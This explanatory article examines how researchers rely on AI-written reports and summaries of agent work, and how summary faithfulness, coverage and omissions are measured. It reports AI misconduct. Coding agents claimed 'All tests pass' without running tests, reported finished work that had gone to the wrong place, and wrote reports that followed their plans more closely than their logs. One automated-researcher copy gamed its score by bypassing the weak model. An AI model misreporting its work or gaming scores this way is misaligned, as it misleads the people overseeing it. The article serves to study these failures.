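# Dependence on AI-written summaries and explanations of AI work

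## What researchers read instead of the work itself

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a terminal. In AI research, agents now write code, launch experiments and analyse the results, often for hours at a time. The people responsible for the work seldom follow each step. They read an account of the work afterwards, and very often an AI system wrote that too. The account may be a closing message, a description of a code change or a summary of what twenty agents did overnight.

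How far researchers can trust an AI-written account depends on how accurately and fully it reflects the *source record*, meaning the code changes, logs, data and transcripts it describes. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source record supports the account's claims, and researchers usually score it claim by claim. *Coverage* is the share of the record's important facts that the account includes. An account can do well on one and badly on the other.

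### From the record to a decision

While an agent works, the software around the model automatically logs each file it opens, each edit and each command. When the work is over, the agent writes a report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the logs with the reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. On average, the claims in a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the session. The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct what kinds of action the agent had taken and how many of each. Its answers scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

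The number of unmentioned actions sounds worse than it is, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and many of the missing actions are presumably file reads and searches that no reader needs. An *omission* here means an important fact that the account leaves out, and a count of unmentioned actions doesn't distinguish those facts from trivial details. It is harder to dismiss the researchers' finding that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more the sequence of steps in its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). They don't claim to know why.

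Other AI models may use or summarize a report before a person acts on it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent resuming a long task in a fresh session depends on notes from earlier sessions. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's Claude model worked in parallel on one research problem and posted their findings to a shared forum, where the other copies could use them to decide what to try next. A model may also condense dozens of reports into one page for a team lead. A person then decides whether to accept the code, rerun the experiment, commit more computing power, or drop the idea.

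The accounts along the way have different jobs.

| Account | What it describes | What the reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | One task or session | What the agent did, what came of it, what remains undone |
| Commit message | One saved set of code changes | What changed and why, for people who read the history later |
| Pull-request description | A proposed set of code changes, up for review before anyone merges it | The purpose of the change, its risks, how the author tested it |
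| Changelog | All changes between two versions | Which changes affect users of the code |
| Code explanation | A piece of existing code | How it works and what depends on it |
| Transcript summary | The full record of an agent's messages and tool calls | What the agent tried, where it failed, whether it overstepped |

A reviewer can check much of a commit message or pull-request description against the *diff*, the line-by-line record of what a change added and removed. Final reports are harder to check because they also contain claims about events, such as whether a command ran, which version a test covered, or where a change ended up. In one SWE-chat session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent pushed a repair and reported that it was "already on that PR". The repair existed, and someone reading the diff would have found nothing wrong. But the pull request had merged more than an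 hour before the agent created the repair, so the merged code didn't contain it.

### Why dependence arises

Researchers read something other than the work itself mainly because agents produce so much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, as Anthropic warns, but they roughly measure how much reviewers have to read. The company reports that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs before they merge, so a model often both writes the code and is among its first readers.

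Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. It gave the count that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Raj reported it in *AI is now building AI*. A person who spent one minute on a report from each agent would need 500 hours.

One of the company's safety monitoring systems examines agents' transcripts after the fact and flags roughly 100,000 a week. Those go to further automated review, and only about 50 cases a week reach a human, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per 1,000, which would imply a total of 50 to 100 million a week.

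All of these figures come from Anthropic, which notes that its method for attributing lines to Claude has gaps and acknowledges that the field has no standard way of measuring such things. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the speed of development. It examined internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This finding doesn't establish how much of the work anyone reads.

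The other numbers don't show what researchers read either, because they measure automation. A line of code counts as Claude's whether an engineer studied it for an hour or approved it from its description. The 50 escalated transcripts are the output of a safety filter and don't show how many experiment logs a researcher opens on an ordinary day. If AI does most of the work, it is plausible that people mostly read summaries, but that is an inference. There is less direct evidence on reading habits. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which seventeen developers said they oversaw agents through spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review.

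### The case for relying on summaries, and the worry

Relying on summaries can still be reasonable, because anyone who delegates work gives up seeing all of it. A professor with six doctoral students, for example, doesn't read their terminal histories.

Human accounts go wrong too. When Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that access to its newest model multiplied their output by about four. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate such gains. People also soften results when they condense them. In the project with nine copies of Claude, the best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. *When AI builds itself*, which two named staff members wrote, says the result "didn't transfer cleanly". That wording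 keeps the caveat, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the method had worked a little.

Without summaries, much of the work agents do would realistically go unread. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. It seems unlikely that anyone would have read 800 diffs carefully, and a decent summary is much better than nothing. A summary that is right nine times in ten is useful to a reader who knows its error rate and has some idea of where the errors are.

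Readers may not have that knowledge, because someone who sees only the account can't tell whether it is good or just looks good. Yang and colleagues drew 435 work reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions and checked each against the conversation and tool records that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37%. This figure comes from everyday software development, not AI research, and includes trivial slips as well as serious ones. They identified no unfaithful claim in most reports, so a developer who checks a few at random may well conclude that checking is a waste of time.

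The usual signs of solid work don't help much. In another of their cases, an agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged. The tests were genuine but didn't check delivery. Gaps in a report aren't much of a warning either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that in sessions where a developer later had to change or remove the agent's code, the share of unmentioned actions was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in the rest. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, agents endorsed code in several final reports even though it had never run in its final form.

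An accurate number can still mislead. The nine copies of Claude were looking for ways in which a weak model could train a stronger one, and each idea was scored on how well it worked. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak model and told the strong one to always pick that answer. The score alone would have looked like progress on the research question. Anthropic caught this, disqualified the entry, and concluded that people must inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

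Readers are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, cites earlier evidence that developers can struggle to tell correct AI-generated work from incorrect work while remaining confident in their judgments.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks an agent to test a new training method, and the agent writes in its final report, "The method raises accuracy from 71% to 74%."

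The logs record that the agent tested the method on five datasets and that average accuracy did rise from 71% to 74%. Accuracy rose on three of the datasets, by 9, 6 and 4 points, and fell by 2 points on each of the other two. The result comes from a single random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the training examples. With another seed, the average might have been 72% or 76%. The agent started a second run with a different seed, but that run crashed partway and the agent excluded it.

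If the agent had written that accuracy rose on all five datasets, that would be a *false claim*, because the logs contradict it and anyone who opens the results can check in a minute. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a real example in which an agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched through the test files during the session and never run them.

Suppose the invented report had included the claim that the method improves accuracy on language tasks. One run on five datasets can't establish that, although nothing in the logs contradicts it and it may be true. A claim that is broader than its source supports is an *overgeneralization*. Yang and colleagues also distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond the evidence. One of their agents tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it load in 19 milliseconds,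 and assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung on the user's next try. The invented report's original wording already overgeneralizes slightly, because "raises" suggests a general property of the method, while "raised, in one run" would have described what happened.

Apart from its verb, the report's main fault is omission. Both numbers in its only sentence match the logs, but it leaves out the single seed, the two datasets where results got worse and the crashed run. How much each omission matters depends on what the researcher is deciding. She can probably ignore the crash if a full disk caused it, but it may be the most important result of the day if the method made training unstable. She needs to know the run crashed before she can ask why.

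The agent could instead have included everything, with the headline figure in the first line and the single seed in the eleventh bullet point, between a list of file paths and a note on software versions. That report would be faithful and complete, but a researcher who read only the first paragraph would believe exactly the same thing as one who got the single sentence. This is a *salience error*, in which an account contains the right facts but gives them the wrong weight.

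Suppose a model reports on a training experiment in one sentence and leaves out a crashed run. Another model then condenses forty such reports into a weekly digest, with one line for this one: "New training method: +3 points." Summarizing summaries is called *layered summarization*. The line accurately summarizes the report, but its reader is now two steps from the logs, and the second model couldn't have mentioned the crashed run because it received only the report.

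## How the faithfulness of a summary is measured

Researchers developed most methods for scoring summaries on news articles, where the source is a few hundred words long and a person can read all of it. They later applied these methods to meetings, phone calls and medical consultations. Every method compares the summary with another text, but methods differ in which text they use and how finely they divide the summary first.

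### From shared words to separate claims

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. If the reference reads "accuracy went from 71% to 74%" and the summary reads "accuracy went from 74% to 71%", the ROUGE-1 score is perfect, because the words are the same. A correct summary in different words scores badly. Researchers still use scores of this kind for commit messages and pull-request descriptions, with old human-written text as the references.

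Entailment measures compare the summary with the source itself, using a model that estimates whether one passage supports another. SummaC (2022) applies such a model to pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary, and combines the scores. This works well when a single source sentence contains the evidence for a claim, but less well for a claim such as an average over five datasets, where the evidence is in five places.

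In question-answering measures such as QAFactEval (2022), a model writes questions, for example "What was the average accuracy with the new method?" The measure then compares the summary's answer with the source's. If they differ, the summary probably contains an error. But if the questions come from the summary, none of them will be about something it omits, such as a crashed run.

A single score for a whole summary doesn't show where the errors are, so *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into atomic claims, each carrying one piece of information, and checks them one at a time. It was first used on biographies, with outside documents as evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024) did this kind of checking with a small model trained on realistic errors written by GPT-4, and matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. Splitting a text into claims takes some judgment, since "accuracy rose on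 three of the five datasets" could be one claim or two. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators who divided the same dialogue turns into claims got an average overlap score of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical lists.

The newest approach is to give a general-purpose language model the source and the summary and instruct it to judge the summary. G-Eval (2023) has the model rate the whole summary on a scale. In *FineSurE*, Song, Su and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check each sentence of the summary and name the type of any error it found. They compared their method with the older ones on two collections of news summaries that people had already scored, 2,246 for faithfulness and 2,500 for coverage. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a measure's scores move exactly in step with the human scores.

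| Measure | Approach | Correlation with human scores: faithfulness | Correlation with human scores: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| SummaC | Entailment | 0.83 | – |
| QAFactEval | Question answering | 0.84 | – |
| G-Eval | Language model, overall rating | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| FineSurE | Language model, sentence by sentence and fact by fact | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The dashes mark metrics that measure only faithfulness. G-Eval has no coverage score either, so Song and colleagues used its coherence rating instead, which may explain some of its poor results. On faithfulness, every measure after ROUGE looks about equally good, but the summaries in that collection came from systems older than ChatGPT, and the measures did much worse in later tests on newer models' summaries.

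They also found that ROUGE-2 ranked the nine summarization systems in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.95), although its correlation with human judgments of individual summaries was only 0.38. So a measure can identify the better summarizer and still be of little use for judging the one summary a researcher is reading.

### Precision and coverage

Claim-by-claim checking leads to two simple formulas:

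$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims in the summary}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{key facts that the summary conveys}}{\text{all key facts in the source record}}$$

Precision measures faithfulness as the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. Some researchers, including Song and colleagues, count sentences instead of claims, so one wrong detail makes the whole sentence count as unfaithful.

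Take the invented training experiment again, and suppose the agent writes only "Average accuracy rose from 71% to 74%." That sentence makes two claims, one about each number, and the logs support both. Precision is 2/2, or 100%. A reasonable list of key facts would be:

1. Average accuracy over the five datasets rose from 71% to 74%.
2. Accuracy fell by 2 points on two of the five.
3. The result rests on a single random seed.
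4. A second run, with another seed, crashed and the agent left it out.

The summary conveys the first of these and none of the caveats, so coverage is 1/4, or 25%.

Suppose a second agent reports the two averages, the single seed and the crash, but writes that accuracy fell on one dataset when it fell on two. Four of its five claims are right, so its precision is 80%, and its coverage is 75%. The first report has higher precision, but most researchers would rather have the second because it would at least prompt them to open the results.

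Neither formula detects a salience error, because a caveat counts the same wherever it appears in the report. Song and colleagues also measure *conciseness*, the share of sentences that convey at least one key fact. This measure penalizes padding, but it doesn't depend on sentence order either.

### Deciding which facts are key

Coverage depends on what the list includes. If its writer decides that the crash was a trivial disk problem, the first report's coverage rises to 33%. If the list contains only the headline, coverage is 100%. Precision doesn't depend on the list, which is probably one reason researchers publish it much more often.

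Song and colleagues prefer to have people write the list of facts. Each fact is a short sentence with one piece of information and at most two or three people, places or things. GPT-4 then marks which facts a reader could infer from the summary. If there is no human-written list, GPT-4 writes one. With machine-written lists, the correlation between GPT-4's results and human coverage scores fell from 0.69 to 0.57, which was still higher than for any older measure they tried.

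Past summaries can also be used to judge which details are important. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on hospital summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The model predicts which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would include, and flags high-scoring sentences that an AI-written summary leaves out. A research group could do the same with its old experiment reports, though the model would also learn to give low scores to whatever the reports' authors habitually left out.

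In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections of medical consultations. Other studies treat these notes as the right answer, but every one had material discrepancies with its transcript, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

Fox and colleagues built their lists of facts from the transcripts instead, and then had models grade how much each fact mattered. Two frontier models barely agreed without guidance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but two graders using a written rubric reached 0.66. The models and the facts also changed between the two runs, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a clinician from outside the study who applied the same rubric blind gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases and was one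 grade off in the other three.

### Why judges miss omissions

Checking a summary claim by claim doesn't reveal which facts it leaves out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) looks for omissions by replacing one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measuring how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should drop sharply if the summary mentions the fact, so a small drop means the summary probably leaves it out.

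More often, people ask a judge whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this method on 500 pairs of medical notes. One note in each pair was clean, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. They measured how often each of eight versions of a judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for removed facts, even though half of the versions were explicitly told to look for gaps. Asking eight times and averaging the scores didn't fix this, and neither did automatically tuning the prompt.

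Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of those without, so it still missed most omissions. Both methods failed when the note mentioned the missing fact in passing elsewhere.

These figures call for some caution because the lead author works for a company that evaluates AI output, the notes are clinical, and the eight basic judges ran with reasoning switched off to match typical budgets. A judge from another model family did somewhat better. One version of it flagged about 20% of incomplete notes with a false-alarm rate under 4%. But it too was far better at finding added or altered facts than missing ones.

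### How well checkers agree with people

Researchers usually test a faithfulness checker against human labels and report its *balanced accuracy*. This is the average of the share of supported items that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported items that it rejects. A checker that guesses at random or accepts everything scores 50%.

For *FaithBench* (2024), Bao, Li and colleagues had 11 annotators label 660 summaries by ten models. The researchers chose summaries on which popular checkers disagreed, so the set is harder to check than ordinary summaries. The best checker, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 58%.

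Better judges raised that score. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared small trained checkers and general models on four human-labelled collections, and the best averaged 77.4%. The best result on FaithBench was 68.8%, though they also dropped the borderline summaries, which makes the task easier. They raised this to 84.0% by showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people had marked in them. Even then, the judge passed 74 of the 396 summaries that contained a clear and unwelcome error. This method also requires annotated summaries of the same source, which don't exist for a new experiment log.

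The largest current comparison is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced, with 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that, as of 15 November 2026, the best published model averaged 79.45% and their own system 79.51%. They sell that system, but they concede that the scores are statistically indistinguishable and have released their predictions for others to check. The labels are public, so any model on the leaderboard may have seen them in training.

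Their system has two or three models check each claim and counts evidence against it only when two of them agree. It accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. When one of those models, a strong commercial one, checked each claim once on its own, it accepted 89.1% of the supported claims and caught 66.6% of the unsupported ones.

Results also varied widely between datasets. On news summaries that ran to several sentences and were mostly right with one detail wrong, the single model caught only 21 of 57 unsupported claims, and the full system caught 33. On a set of expert questions with long answers, every leading system scored close to 60%. An agent's final report looks more like the texts in these two datasets than those in the datasets where checkers approach 90%.

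### Disagreement among annotators

Unreliable labels account for some of the missing 20 points. In the first round of *FaithBench*, when annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the annotators discussed their differences, it reached 0.75 on clear cases, but it was 0.58 when they also had to separate out the questionable ones. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives 0.4 to 0.7 as the usual range for tasks like this.

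Annotators can often tell when their judgments are less reliable. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators labeled 560 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on claims where none of them reported doubt and 0.38 where at least one did. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) uses a separate label for ambiguity, so annotators don't have to mark a vague sentence as faithful or unfaithful.

When a checker and a label conflict, the checker is sometimes right. *DeepFact* (2026) examined 36 cases out of 200 where its checker contradicted a benchmark, and judged that 32 were probably due to label noise. The number should be discounted a little because the developers were assessing their own checker. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), five researchers reviewed examples that an automatic filter had flagged as possibly mislabelled or ambiguous, and they agreed with each other on only 52.4% of them. In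 *NewsBench* (2026), professional fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had accepted and an AI judge had called false. They found that the judge was right, or had at least identified a real ambiguity, in 60% of them.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, describe a more systematic problem with human labels. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They suspected that annotators who give one label per summary are more lenient, and approve a summary if most of it is supported. To test this, they had five language models judge every sentence separately in four benchmarks. On two benchmarks, the human label followed the average sentence score more closely than the worst sentence's score for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. They also sampled summaries that people had labelled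 faithful but in which all five models objected to the same sentence or sentences. On manual review, 61 of 78 such sentences were unfaithful.

This affects how far a high score can be trusted. If an otherwise good summary is labeled faithful despite one bad sentence, a checker that accepts it will score higher than a stricter one that rejects it. The stricter checker is better for research reports, because the bad sentence may be the one about the result.

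### Long sources and claims that need inference

Most of this testing used short texts. The middle half of the passages in *FaithBench* ran from 106 to 380 words. Hobbs and Hinson sorted LLM-AggreFact by length and found that the single model's balanced accuracy fell from 80.2% on sources under 200 words to 74.7% on sources of 800 words or more. Their full system's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.4%. An agent's log can be many times longer than 800 words, and it is unclear how far the decline continues.

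The length of the source matters partly because a good summary compresses it. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) applied seven kinds of meaning-preserving edit to summaries of long documents and compared six measures' scores before and after. The measures were less reliable on dense claims that relate to large parts of the source. "The method helped on most datasets" is such a claim, because no single line of the log contains it and checking it means finding five results and counting the improvements.

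In *FECT* (2025), people checked AI-written claims about customer-service calls. They could agree on claims that the conversation only implied, as long as some message supported them. They disagreed on claims about a caller's mood, or about how one thing related to another, when no message supported them. Research reports contain many claims of this second kind. For example, "The run crashed because the learning rate was too high" is a causal claim, but the log may record only the crash.

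Judges differ in how strict they are about inference, and the choice of how strict to be is partly arbitrary. *MÖVE* describes GPT-4o Mini as tending to require explicit support in the source. Hobbs and Hinson's system had a similar fault on claims drawn from Wikipedia. It accepted 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the single model, mostly because it rejected fair paraphrases.

A judge may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the summary. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to text from their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

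### Reading a published rate

Vectara, a company that regularly ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content, released new figures in October 2026. Hobbs and Hinson report that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Models may be becoming less faithful, but there are other possible explanations for these figures.

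The share of summaries that contain an error depends partly on their length. Vectara's ranking has traditionally counted a summary as bad if it contains any unsupported content. Suppose two models each get 98% of their claims right, and the errors fall independently. If the first writes three claims per summary, about 6% of its summaries will contain an error (1 − 0.98³). If the second writes ten, about 18% will (1 − 0.98¹⁰), even though its precision is the same and its coverage may well be better. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of coding-agent reports. With four claims to a report, the median in the same collection of sessions, this is compatible with roughly 89% of claims being sound.

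The checker's own mistakes can distort a rate even more. If 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a checker with the same error rates as Hobbs and Hinson's system would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 172 of the 950 supported ones. The published rate of unsupported claims would be 21% instead of the true 5%, and fewer than one flag in five would point to a real error. A developer can adjust a checker to raise fewer false alarms, but then it misses more errors.

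Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute numbers, provided that every model is tested with the same sources, instructions and checker. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), three judges ranked the summarizers in much the same order. A published rate is therefore decent evidence for choosing between two models to summarize short articles, but weak evidence of how either would do on a long experiment log. It also doesn't measure what the summaries left out. As Tamber and colleagues point out, a model that copied the whole article would technically avoid every hallucination. A model that wrote only "Average accuracy rose from 71% to 74%" would also avoid them, even if it left out every other finding.

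## Tests of AI summaries of technical documents

A summary can have every number right and still overstate the conclusions of its source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often this happens by comparing the scope of the conclusions in 4,900 summaries of scientific and medical papers with the originals. The summaries came from ten language models, the newest from early 2025.

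They called a conclusion *generalized* if it took any of these forms:

- a generic claim, which describes a whole category of people or things without a number or limit, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would have tied it to the people in the study
- a recommendation, for instance that doctors should consider a treatment

One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar in that group. That sentence omits the doses, the 26-week period, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

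Most of the summaries (4,300) were of abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were of full medical articles. Two experts classified every text. A third, who didn't know which texts came from a model, classified 100 of them and agreed closely with the others (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95).

The table shows the percentage of texts that contained a generalized conclusion when the source was a medical abstract. The "accuracy" column gives results for a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

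| Text | Plain request | "Accuracy" request |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that six of the ten models broadened claims significantly and that none of the Claude models did, so they recommend Claude for summarizing science. That's reasonable for Claude 2 and fairly reasonable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts contained, almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the six. The p-values were 0.064 and 0.047 respectively, and neither meets the threshold of 0.025 they had set to allow for multiple tests.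 The sample of 100 abstracts was too small to be sure that Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened claims, but the result doesn't show that it was faithful.

### Prompts, temperature and the comparison with experts

Across the models tested, asking for accuracy backfired, raising the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. The researchers suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, though they didn't test this. They tried only one wording, which didn't mention scope. A later experiment, described below, found that more specific instructions do help.

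*Temperature* is the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature of 0, the most predictable setting, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. This is useful to people who call a model through a programming interface, but many chat apps don't let users change the setting.

The researchers compared the AI summaries of the 100 full articles with expert-written summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The expert summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

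If 25% of the expert summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 62% of the AI summaries did, which is about 2.5 times the rate, not five times. The figure also averages over models whose ratios ranged from roughly 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison didn't include any Claude models.

### Whether a broader claim is an error

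Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with their source texts and did not test whether the broader claims were true. They give two reasons for using the source text as the standard. First, a user who asks only for a summary is asking for the text's own claims, so any change of scope is a fault. Second, the original researchers may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it.

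Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study counts normal features of summaries as errors. Abstracts are among the most cautiously worded parts of a paper, and discussion sections often generalize much further. People read summaries to find out what a result means, which takes some interpretation. On this view, the study shows that models loosen the wording of abstracts, but it can't distinguish exaggeration from the inferences scientists routinely make.

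Some of the study's examples support him. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in certain heart patients, and the study marked down the summary for saying that the diet "should be considered" for them. Outright shifts to a recommendation were also rare. When given a plain request on 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo made 5 such shifts, compared with 51 to a generic claim and 41 to the present tense.

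The objection is weaker against the comparison with experts, because the *Journal Watch* experts also condensed whole articles, and they did so without broadening the claims much. Grawitch replies that a digest for clinicians is an unusually careful kind of summary. This is a fair point about summaries in general, but a researcher deciding whether to build on an experiment is much more like a clinician reading *Journal Watch* than a member of the public reading a news story. The exact scope of a claim affects what the researcher should try next, even if the broader claim later turns out to be true.

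### Later models

Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on the paper reporting the study, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalizations didn't reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and it involves only one paper.

A much larger test covers models from 2026, but it examines reports that draw on many documents, so it isn't a replication. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use the term *smoothing* for when a report states a conclusion more decisively than its cited documents justify. For each main conclusion, one agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as materially misleading.

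On 65 research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The GPT models did better than the Claude models here, the reverse of the earlier pattern, so one test isn't enough to treat any company's models as the safe choice.

The absolute rates are probably somewhat too high. When a person scored a sample of the same conclusions, they agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Two human scorers also sometimes disagreed with each other (a kappa of 0.62 at that threshold).

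One recurring pattern, which Singha Roy and colleagues call unsupported composition, looks especially relevant to AI research. A report cited evidence that each of three techniques can make a model cheaper to run, and concluded that using them together ensures low cost at the largest scale, although none of the evidence tested the combination. Other conclusions omitted the conditions under which a result held, or used phrases such as "definitively proves".

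Part of the problem was that the agents had hardly read their sources. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and otherwise relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers therefore had both models write the reports again. This time they gave the models the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

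| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents, with instructions | 12% | 25% |

This is the best evidence here that prompting can reduce overgeneralization, provided the model is also given the evidence. The instructions were to make calibrated claims, which is more specific than a general warning against inaccuracies.

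*Not too long do read* (2025) tested very short summaries of scientific papers and found that larger models didn't necessarily do better than smaller ones. The test didn't include the leading commercial models.

### What summaries leave out

The results so far all concern claims that summaries make. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which facts models leave out. Thirteen models, none newer than GPT-4o, summarized the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and the researchers checked which standard questions about a document could be answered from the summary at each length. The documents were abstracts of medical trials, sections of papers on astrophysics and language technology, and meeting transcripts that averaged nearly 11,000 words.

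Summaries of medical trials included the topic and the disease even at 10 words, but the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly at 100 words or more. Three physicians each rated the importance of statistical results 5, the top score, while what the models included corresponded to a rating of about 2.5. The summaries covered adverse effects fairly consistently when the abstracts discussed them, which only 26% did.

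Asking a model which facts it considers important is a poor way to predict which ones it will include in a summary. When a model summarized the same text five times, it mostly included the same facts (an agreement of 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect). But when models rated how important each question was, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.45 from one run to the next, and of 0.33 with their own behaviour when summarizing.

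The models' choices also matched the experts' priorities poorly. The average correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that picked sentences at random. The experts disagreed among themselves too, with correlations of 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for medical trials but only 0.26 for the language-technology papers and 0.16 for astrophysics. They were rating questions for a whole type of document, and some facts matter in one paper and not in another. But the models matched the experts poorly even on medical trials, where the experts agreed more with each other.

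Models from different companies often agreed with each other about as much as models from the same company did, so a second summary from a different model may well leave out the same facts as the first.

### Where a fact appears

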